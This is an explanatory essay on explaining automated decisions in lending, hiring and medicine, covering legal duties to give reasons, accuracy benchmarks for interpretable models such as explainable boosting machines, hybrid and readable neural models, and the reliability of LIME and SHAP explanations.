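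They propose three kinds of evidence that could show it. One is an error in the file that would change the decision if corrected. Another is a relevant fact that the model never received. For example, Nadia may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, or a student whom a program flags for cheating may have saved her drafts.

The third is disagreement among equally good models, such as the two rule lists that gave different predictions for 19-year-old Daniel. Suppose a lender could have ended up with any of 100 models that its developers had equal reason to trust, and 40 of them would approve Nadia while 60 would refuse her. Whichever answer her data justify, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. If the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model, it in effect picked one at random, and had at least a 40% chance of picking one that misjudges her. Since most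 of the models would refuse Nadia, the disagreement is a better reason to have a person review her application than to approve it outright.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting applicants see the data about them and enter a limited number of changes to see how the model's output changes. Huang and Grote propose something similar, as does *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which calls it a right of counterfactual interrogation. Nadia could then test the effect of the district herself, whatever the lender told her. Limiting the number of tries would make the model harder to copy or game, but applicants would miss some problems because they would have to guess which changes to try.

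### The duties in force and on the way

Several laws now give people some right to reasons:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | automated decisions with serious effects | meaningful information about the logic | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | the same | in most permitted cases, human review and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | credit checks that involve automated processing | an explanation and human review | 20 November 2026 |
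| EU AI Act, Article 86 | decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | the role of the AI and the main elements of the decision | originally 2 August 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | refusals of credit | the specific main reasons | 1970s |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | consequential decisions | an explanation | 1 January 2027 |

The GDPR rights apply only if the decision is based solely on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid them by having an employee approve each result. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder when the employee nearly always follows the score. For consumer credit, the new directive closes most of this gap because it applies whenever automated processing is involved. Its wording on explanations is close to the GDPR's, so *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what lenders must explain.

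Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the last word. It applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Its start date has become uncertain. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems.

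American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and "you did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, said in 2022 and 2023 that this duty applied even if a lender's model was too complex to explain. It withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the statute remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The reasons can be very short. Under the official commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

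Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect in its original form. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. On 27 April 2026 a judge suspended enforcement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). In May the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which keeps a duty to explain consequential decisions.

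### Who has the evidence

An organisation that must explain a decision often cannot. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes companies that record what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, instructions or thresholds that shaped the answer. A lender with only these records may give a customer a plausible reason but be unable to check that it is the real one. Resubmitting the customer's application may not help either if the provider has since updated the model.

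In hiring, applicants may not know that software has scored them. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 and over pursue the age claims together, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that its software considers only qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

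More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that for the great majority there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) adds that, by Workday's account, applicants got the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This may help Workday's defence, since it suggests the features made little difference. It also shows why applicants lack evidence, because nobody can tell from a rejection whether software played a part. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

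Eightfold's software gives job applicants a "Match Score" that predicts how well they suit a job. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, want the court to treat this score as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Employers would then have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. Applicants would not need to prove discrimination. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs say Eightfold also collects social media profiles and location data. Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argues it supplies software for employers' internal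 use and is not a consumer reporting agency.

The public can find it hard to learn how a government uses AI. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in several states to evaluate requests for medical care. On 25 March, the digital rights group EFF (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the trial. EFF is seeking facts about the trial as a whole, which patients would need before they could judge the reasons for an individual refusal.

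### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations may also lead people to accept decisions that they should challenge. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among those given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

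Fewer appeals would be welcome if the people who gave up had no case. But the study varied the explanation and not whether the ruling was correct, so it cannot show whether explanations discourage bad appeals more than good ones. The participants also only imagined the ruling, and someone facing prison may be harder to discourage. Still, a company that wants fewer complaints has a reason to write explanations that sound respectful and contain little to dispute.

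### What partial reasons can still do

Even an incomplete explanation can expose a factual error. Suppose Nadia's file still lists a $1,000 loan she repaid last year. If the lender tells her that $1,000 less debt would have been enough, she is likely to check her debt figure and find the mistake. She doesn't need to know the formula or whether the model is any good. Once the lender corrects the figure, its own rule requires it to approve her.

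People do find such errors when they can look. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study in which about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a fifth got at least one error corrected without needing an explanation of the scoring model, and about 5% moved into a better risk category as a result.

However, whether Nadia succeeds depends on which true explanation the lender gives her. If the lender had mentioned only her income, she would have had no reason to look at her debts. She would be better protected if every refusal came with a copy of the data behind it, because she could then find the old loan whichever explanation the lender gave.

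## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

If Nadia's lender used a model that anyone could read, the lender could show her the whole calculation, and she would not have to rely on whichever explanation it chose to give. The usual objection is that such a model would make more mistakes. For tabular data, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a good test of this objection because it is among the most accurate models that people can still inspect in full. An EBM has one curve for each input and adds up the curves' values.

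### How an explainable boosting machine works

An EBM that predicts loan defaults has the form

log-odds of default = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …

The log-odds of a risk *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. β₀ is a starting value, the same for everyone. Each *x* is one input, such as the applicant's debt, and each *f* with a single input is a curve the lender can plot. The terms with two inputs cover a few selected pairs, and the lender can plot each as a coloured grid. Logistic regression has a similar form, but each of its curves is a straight line, whereas an EBM can learn that the risk jumps after a second missed payment and then levels off.

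Training uses boosting, in which a program builds a long series of small decision trees, fitting each one to the errors the earlier trees left. The widely used programs LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost build boosted trees that can combine any of the inputs. A single tree may mix five or six inputs, and nobody can summarise a thousand such trees.

In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), each tree may use only one input. The program fits a small tree using the first input, adds a small fraction of that tree's prediction to the model, moves on to the next input, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The small steps spread the predictive contribution across related inputs, such as income and rent, whereas large steps would assign most of it to the first one. The program then adds up all the trees for each input, which gives one stepped curve per input. Finally, it finds the pairs of inputs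 that would reduce the remaining error most and fits a term to each pair.

Suppose a lender's EBM gives the following values for an applicant called Marta:

| Term | Marta's data | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.2 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | +0.9 |
| Debt as a share of income | 35% | +0.4 |
| Years in current job | 6 | −0.5 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | −0.3 |
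| Pair: missed payments and debt share | 1 and 35% | +0.3 |
| Total | | −1.4 |

Log-odds of −1.4 correspond to a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^1.4), or about 20%. If Marta proves that the missed payment was her bank's mistake, the lender sets missed payments to zero and looks up the two terms that involve them again. If they are now −0.2 and −0.1, the total drops to −2.9 and the risk to about 5%. These contributions are the numbers the model adds up, so no separate method has to estimate them.

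An EBM cannot fully represent effects that depend on three or more inputs at once. If a drug is dangerous only for patients who are over 70 and have kidney disease, the danger depends on all three inputs together, and an EBM can only approximate it with pairs of inputs. An EBM is also much longer than a three-rule list. With 37 inputs, it has 37 curves plus the pairs. Marta could check her own values, but hardly anyone could keep the whole model in mind.

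The curves can reveal faults in the data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted a forerunner of the EBM to pneumonia patients' records. Like the neural network in London's example, the model rated asthma as protective, but doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many large decision trees.

### The gap on benchmarks

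That was one dataset, and benchmarks now cover many more. TabArena is a public leaderboard for models of tabular data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, describe how they examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept 51. They rejected the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. The main ranking uses Elo, a rating system best known from chess, in which

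expected win rate of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A model wins on a dataset if its error is lower. Erickson and colleagues set the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard of October 2026, which has 99 entries. Many are the same method with different amounts of tuning. These are five of them:

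| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| EBM, tuned | interpretable | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | averaged trees | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | interpretable | 949 | 34.6% |

LightGBM leads the EBM by 147 points, which means it should win on about 70% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular, the top entry, should beat the EBM on about 99%. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the EBM's position, because its developers supplied the range of settings and the TabArena team tried 200 combinations. The EBM ranks above tuned random forests, although the margins of error overlap. For organisations that now use random forests, the leaderboard gives no general reason to accept an unreadable model.

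Elo reflects how often a model wins but not by how much. Improvability measures the percentage by which the best entry's error on each dataset is lower than the model's own, averaged across datasets. For tasks with two possible outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on such a task, and so an error of 0.20. On TabArena's classification datasets, improvability averages 22.7% for the EBM, 20.0% for LightGBM and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular. If these averages held for this task, the error would be about 0.155 for the best entry, 0.193 for LightGBM and 0.164 for Kumo-Tabular, giving the last two AUCs of 0.807 and 0.836. So LightGBM often beats the EBM, but by little, while the advantage of Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, is large enough to matter in many decisions.

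Results are similar for plain accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) measured it in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. TabICLv2 is another tabular foundation model.

| Collection | Datasets | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
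|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The EBM was about as accurate as CatBoost on two collections and one or two percentage points behind on the others. TabICLv2 made between 1.4 and 5.1 fewer errors per 100 cases than the EBM.

### Tabular foundation models

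Boosted trees were the standard choice for tabular data for years, and much of the older debate about interpretability compared them with readable models. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees on most benchmarks. A developer trains a large neural network once, usually on millions of artificial tables, to predict one column from the others. A lender can then give the network its whole file of past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without any training on loans. The network described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has 220 million weights and accepts tables of up to a million rows.

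These models are especially hard to inspect. Even with the weights, the lender has no separate model of lending to examine, because each prediction depends on a general-purpose network and potentially on every loan in the file. Secrecy can make inspection harder. Prior Labs publishes the weights of its standard version but offers its most accurate version, Thinking, through an API.

Their lead is smaller on BeyondArena, a harder set of tests that includes predicting outcomes at later dates or in groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs found that well-tuned ordinary neural networks still did better than its model on such tasks and on very large tables. In the rankings that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, Kumo-Tabular's lead over the strongest version of LightGBM corresponds to an expected win rate of 96% on TabArena but 83% on BeyondArena. The BeyondArena results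 matter for high-stakes decisions because courts and lenders always apply a model to people who come after those in its training data. BeyondArena's ranking does not include the EBM, so it does not show whether the EBM's disadvantage shrinks too.

### Studies that found little or no gap

Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven models that add up curves, including the EBM, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After about 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is good evidence about the black boxes that most organisations have used so far, but little evidence about the newest foundation models.

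*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) did include foundation models among the ten models it compared. The task was to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. The researchers decided in advance that a difference in AUC of less than 0.005 would not matter. The EBM and XGBoost both reached 0.8430, CatBoost reached 0.8439, and the foundation model TabICL reached 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes.

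The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of the survey had reported AUCs near 0.89. All ten models reached that level, but only when their inputs included whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or had had a chest scan. These often result from heart disease that doctors have already found, so they are of little use in screening for it. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

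The EBM also helped the team examine a fairness problem. With a single threshold, it detected 75% of the heart attacks among women and 89% of those among men. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of about four percentage points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Editing the terms and adjusting each group's starting value reduced the gap to one point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked just as well for XGBoost, so narrowing the gap did not require an interpretable model, but the EBM's terms showed where sex affected the prediction.

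*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It included no black boxes, so it cannot settle whether interpretable models are less accurate, but it shows when the choice among them matters. On the 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, the best methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Both clearly beat linear models. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage, but the results of most methods overlapped and no ranking was consistent across datasets.

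### Why the results differ

Both sets of findings can be correct. If the heart survey were part of TabArena, the EBM would lose to CatBoost and TabICL, and Elo would count both as full defeats even though the differences in AUC were 0.001 or less. Averages over many datasets also hide how a model does on each one. In *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues added imaginary models to TabArena's results. A model that came sixth on every dataset would have topped the Elo ranking, while one that came first on just over half of the datasets and last on the rest would not have reached the top ten. A court will use a model only on its own data, so it should compare models on those data.

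Noise probably explains part of the difference. The theory of Rashomon sets suggests that complex models gain little when chance decides much of the outcome. In the heart study, even logistic regression reached 0.8405, which left little room for more complex models to improve. Re-arrest and loan default are also noisy. Foundation models may even be at a disadvantage on such tasks. Before training their network, Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables in which the outcome is too hard to predict, and they warn that this may make the network less accurate on noisy real data.

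The amount of data also matters. A foundation model has already learned patterns from other tables, which should help most when an organisation has few records of its own. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows, whereas TabICL had about 265,000 in the heart study. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in other ways. If the amount of data does have this effect, a clinic with a few hundred patients would lose the most accuracy by using an EBM, and a national credit bureau would lose the least.

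The EBM does worst on regression. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, its rating of 1,105 is below that of tuned random forests, and LightGBM should beat it 88% of the time, compared with 65% on classification datasets. If an EBM's typical error in predicting house prices were €10,000, the average improvability figures would imply an error of about €9,350 for LightGBM and €8,400 for Kumo-Tabular. Across the 119 regression datasets in the comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, the EBM's error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's. Organisations therefore have more reason to check how much accuracy they would lose with an interpretable model when they predict amounts, such as a drug dose or the cost of a claim, than when they predict yes or no.

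### What a small difference in AUC means for people

Whether a difference matters depends on how many people it affects and what happens to them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also applied their models to the following year's survey without retraining them or changing the thresholds, which they had set in the first year to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks. The EBM's AUC was 0.8395 and TabICL's was 0.8411. In this survey, 5,440 of every 100,000 people had had a heart attack.

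| Per 100,000 people | EBM | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks caught | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Heart attacks missed | 767 | 778 |
| Others correctly cleared | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| False alarms | about 32,530 | about 31,960 |

The EBM missed 11 fewer people but raised about 570 more false alarms. The extra false alarms hardly matter if each one leads to a phone call from a nurse, but they would matter more if each one led to an invasive test. Both models flag about a third of the people who have never had a heart attack, so moving the threshold would change far more outcomes than switching models.

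The larger gap from the TabArena example, an AUC of 0.80 against 0.836, would matter more. If the scores of people with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, a model that must catch 85% of cases would correctly clear about 56% of people without the condition at an AUC of 0.80, and about 64% at 0.836. Among the same 100,000 people, the better model would avoid about 7,000 false alarms. A hospital would need a strong reason to give up that benefit for a readable model, and should first check whether better inputs could close the gap.

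### Images

An EBM cannot usefully plot single pixels, so for images researchers have built neural networks that must pass through a step people can inspect.

One type is the prototype network, such as the bird classifiers that Rudin describes. In the best-known version, published by Chaofan Chen and colleagues in 2019, an ordinary network turns each region of a bird photo into a list of numbers. The system measures how similar each list is to the lists for stored prototypes, which are parts of training photos, such as the head of one cardinal. It keeps the highest similarity score for each prototype, then calculates a weighted sum of these scores for each species. Its accuracy on 200 species ranged from about 3 percentage points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below, depending on which network the researchers started from.

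A person can see that the system matched one bird's head to another's, but not why. An opaque network calculates the similarity, which could be based on the colour, the shape of the beak or the blur of the photo. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely visible changes, such as those from image compression, could alter which regions the system treated as similar.

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

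image → named concepts → output.

A model might grade arthritis from a knee X-ray in two steps. It first estimates concepts such as how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs, then uses only these estimates to grade the arthritis. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that estimate and get a new grade. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) found that such a model graded knees slightly more accurately than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades instead of 0.441. On bird photos, a two-step model with 112 concepts was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

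However, information can leak past the concepts. The first step usually produces probabilities, and during training their exact values can come to carry other information. A bone-spur probability of 0.71 might mean "spur, older patient" and 0.74 "spur, younger patient", while a doctor reads both as "probably a spur". Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They gave a model two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and removed all the 4s and 5s from the data. The concepts should have been useless, but the model could still tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance.

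Developers can block much of the leakage by training the second step on the true concepts instead of the estimates. In Koh's bird experiment, this raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Some of the accuracy of the model trained on estimates may therefore have come from information outside its named concepts.

In medicine, a direct comparison found that a more interpretable model was less accurate. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. In 2024, Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, published a simplified version called AsymMirai. It keeps Mirai's first layers, which turn the image into numerical features, but replaces the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The predicted risk depends on the largest difference, and a radiologist can see where it is. AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 for cancer within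 one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. Each gap is ten times the difference that the heart study treated as too small to matter. The result also suggests that much of what Mirai detects is asymmetry between the breasts, which nobody could have learned from its output alone.

### Language models built to be readable

Researchers can try to decode an ordinary language model's internals after training, or build a model that is easier to read from the start. Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model for text. To classify a restaurant review, it first scores the review on concepts such as poor value or friendly staff, then adds up the scores using weights that people can read. On several standard tasks, it was about as accurate as an ordinary language model trained for the same purpose. But classifying reviews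 is much easier than writing an answer, and the network that scores the concepts is still opaque.

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models in which they had forced almost all the weights to be zero, leaving each unit with so few connections that people can trace them. They could follow, step by step, how one model records whether a quotation in computer code opened with a single or a double mark and then closes it with the same one. The parts responsible for such simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But the researchers estimated that such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, and they had not kept models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. The leading models have many thousands of times more weights than that.

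The start-up Guide Labs released a larger model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has 8 billion weights and passes most of its information through a layer of concepts. People supplied about 33,000 of these, and the model learned about 100,000 more during training. The company reports that the concept layer accounts for about 84% of what determines each word, and that the model performs in the range of others trained on two to seven times as much data. This is good evidence that a mid-sized language model can have a readable structure without a severe loss of performance. The model is still not readable in the way a points table is, because nobody can review 133,000 concepts, people did not define most of them, and the remaining 16% of what determines each word bypasses them.

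### Hybrids, and how much of them people can read

Several groups have tried to combine the accuracy of a tabular foundation model or neural network with a readable last step. The value of these models to someone like Marta depends on how far back from the output she can follow the calculation.

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of TabICL with a weighted average. Their model, KernelICL, predicts a borrower's risk from the outcomes of past borrowers and gives more weight to those it treats as similar. On 55 datasets, its most accurate version was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the full TabICL.

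A lender could show Marta every weight, but there would be too many. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity,

exp(−the sum of *wᵢ* ln *wᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight of past case *i*. If five cases have equal weight, the perplexity is 5. In the versions with tuned settings, it averaged between 12% and 29% of the training data. With 10,000 past loans, Marta would have to look through the equivalent of 1,200 to 2,900. A version that uses only five past cases is short enough to read, but its accuracy was 81.3%.

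Even then, Marta could not tell why the model picked those five borrowers as similar to her, because it measures similarity with 512 numbers that the network computes. On a diabetes dataset, the patients it picked were especially close in blood sugar and body-mass index, both recognised risk factors. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one small dataset.

Eisenberg and colleagues propose TICL³, a model that gives each person their own linear formula. It starts from one formula for everybody, uses a foundation model to find up to 400 similar past cases, and corrects the formula to fit those cases. TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, but it was more accurate than CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

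Marta could recompute her score from her formula, but she could not check how the foundation model chose the 400 cases, and most of the accuracy can depend on that choice. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76% of the time, and the corrected formula was right 90% of the time. An input with a coefficient of zero may still have affected who counted as similar, so Marta could not rule out her age as a factor just because the formula leaves it out. In a faster variant, every coefficient was zero for 44% of the real cases tested, so those people got no reasons from the formula.

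Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) describe their model in *XNNTAB* as fully interpretable. A neural network turns each case into a set of learned features, and the model adds them up with fixed weights. On six of seven datasets it came within 0.02 of XGBoost on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the seventh it was 0.064 behind.

A separate program interprets the features by looking for a rule that describes the cases in which each one is strongly active. In a dataset about income, one rule describes females aged 18 or younger who work 24 hours a week or less, but it covers only 24% of the cases that strongly activate the feature. The best rules the researchers list for this dataset cover 82%, and for some features the program finds no rule, although the model still uses them. An average prediction for this dataset adds up about 29 active features.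 This final addition is exact, but the feature labels are post-hoc explanations.

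## Can explanations added afterwards be trusted?

XNNTAB's feature labels are one kind of post-hoc explanation, but most such explanations accompany models that are much harder to read. Many companies and researchers favour adding explanations to an opaque model as a compromise. A lender, for example, keeps the most accurate model it can find and uses a separate program to explain the outputs, so that staff can look for errors and customers who ask why get an answer.

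Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made an influential case for explanations added afterwards. They showed that a bad model can do well on a test. One program sorted internet posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right about 94% of the test posts. Explanations of its outputs showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. It was right about only 57% of web pages on the two subjects. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the posts (89%) but better on the web pages (69%), so a developer who looked only at the first test would have chosen the wrong version. Online workers with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better version after seeing explanations for a few posts.

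In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw which parts of each photo had influenced the output, only three still trusted the model, and 25 mentioned snow. This was an easy case because the model had one obvious flaw, but an accuracy test on similar photos would have missed that flaw.

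### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro and colleagues produced these explanations with a method called LIME. Suppose a lender's model gives Karim a 50% risk of default, and he has one missed payment and one recent application for another loan. LIME makes many altered copies of his application, each with some of the facts removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a short formula to the results, choosing the one with the lowest value of

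sum over all copies of closeness × (model's output − formula's output)².

Closeness is high for copies that resemble Karim's real application and falls quickly as they differ from it. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few facts, and the weights are the explanation. For a photo, LIME greys out patches instead of removing facts. LIME needs only black-box access, but it has to query the model many times. In the 2016 experiments, explaining one prediction by a random forest took 5,000 copies and about three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

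### Shapley values by hand

The other widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program starts with none of Karim's facts, adds them one at a time, and credits each fact with the change in the output. Since the order can affect how much credit each fact gets, the program averages over all possible orders.

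Suppose the lender's model gives a 10% risk to people with neither mark against them, 10% to people with only one, and 50% to people with both. If the missed payment comes first, it adds nothing, and the new application then adds 40 points. If the new application comes first, it adds nothing, and the missed payment adds 40. Each fact therefore has a Shapley value of 20 points, and 10 + 20 + 20 gives Karim's 50%. With *n* inputs, the general formula for input *i* is

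value of *i* = sum over all sets *S* of other inputs of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! × (output with *S* and *i* − output with *S* alone),

where |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of dividing up a prediction has three properties they considered desirable. One is that the contributions add up to the prediction. Another is that an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

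The result still leaves out something Karim needs to know. The table compares the lender's model with two others that would also put his risk at 50%. The LIME weights assume that there are equal numbers of each kind of copy and that each removed fact cuts a copy's closeness to a quarter of its previous value.

| How the model works | Neither | Only a missed payment | Only a new application | Both | Shapley value of each fact | LIME weight of each fact |
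|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk rises only if both are present | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20 | 32 |
| Each adds the same amount | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Either one is enough | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 | 8 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models. But if Karim waits until the new application no longer counts, his risk falls to 10% under the first model and 30% under the second, and stays the same under the third. LIME distinguishes the models because it gives most weight to copies that differ from his application by one fact. However, its formula for the first model is badly wrong for applications less like his, and would give a risk of about −16% to someone with neither mark. The weights also depend on how fast closeness falls as copies differ more from his application. If all copies counted equally, LIME too would give 20 in every row.

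Most models cannot run with a fact missing, so SHAP programs usually fill the gap with values from other people's records. They often treat the inputs as unrelated, which can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Karim's explanation then depends partly on what the model predicts for these impossible people.

### Wrong for one case in ten

Rudin objects that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

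Rudin's main example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later offences. Rudin replies that ProPublica's model used race, but COMPAS may not. Age and criminal record are both correlated with race, so a model that handles them too crudely can use race to fit the scores better, even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

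Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 19 and 5 at age 24. An analyst puts both ages into one group, "under 25". If two thirds of the Black defendants in this group are 19, but only a third of the white defendants are, and the rest are 24, their average scores are 7 and 6. The analyst would find a one-point difference between Black and white defendants in the same age group, although the score doesn't use race. ProPublica did put ages into broad groups, but without the formula nobody outside the company can tell how much of its result this grouping explains.

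Rudin's objection does not apply to ProPublica's other main finding, because that finding required only the COMPAS scores and later arrests, not an explanation of how COMPAS works. Among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher-risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' re-arrest rates differ.

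Rudin is right that a good match between outputs does not show that two models use the same facts. LIME and SHAP avoid the particular mistake she describes because they change only the facts that the model receives. If race is not one of those facts, it cannot appear in the explanation. ProPublica could not use such methods because it had no way to run COMPAS on altered data about defendants.

But her conclusion about the black box goes too far. A bad explanation does not make a model inaccurate, and a good test can show that a model is accurate without any explanation. The harm a wrong explanation does depends on how it is used. Suppose a hospital studies explanations for 200 X-rays, and 20 of them are wrong. If 90 explanations highlight the label in the corner of the image, the 20 wrong ones cannot account for the pattern, and engineers can confirm that the model relies on the label by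 covering the labels and running it again. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) recommends using explanations this way, as one signal alongside other ways of finding faults and testing models.

Karim, by contrast, gets a single explanation and cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. The errors may also be more common among unusual applicants, because a simple approximation is least likely to fit them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the explanation matches the model near each case and telling the user the result. That would warn Karim about a poor match, but he would still need a better explanation.

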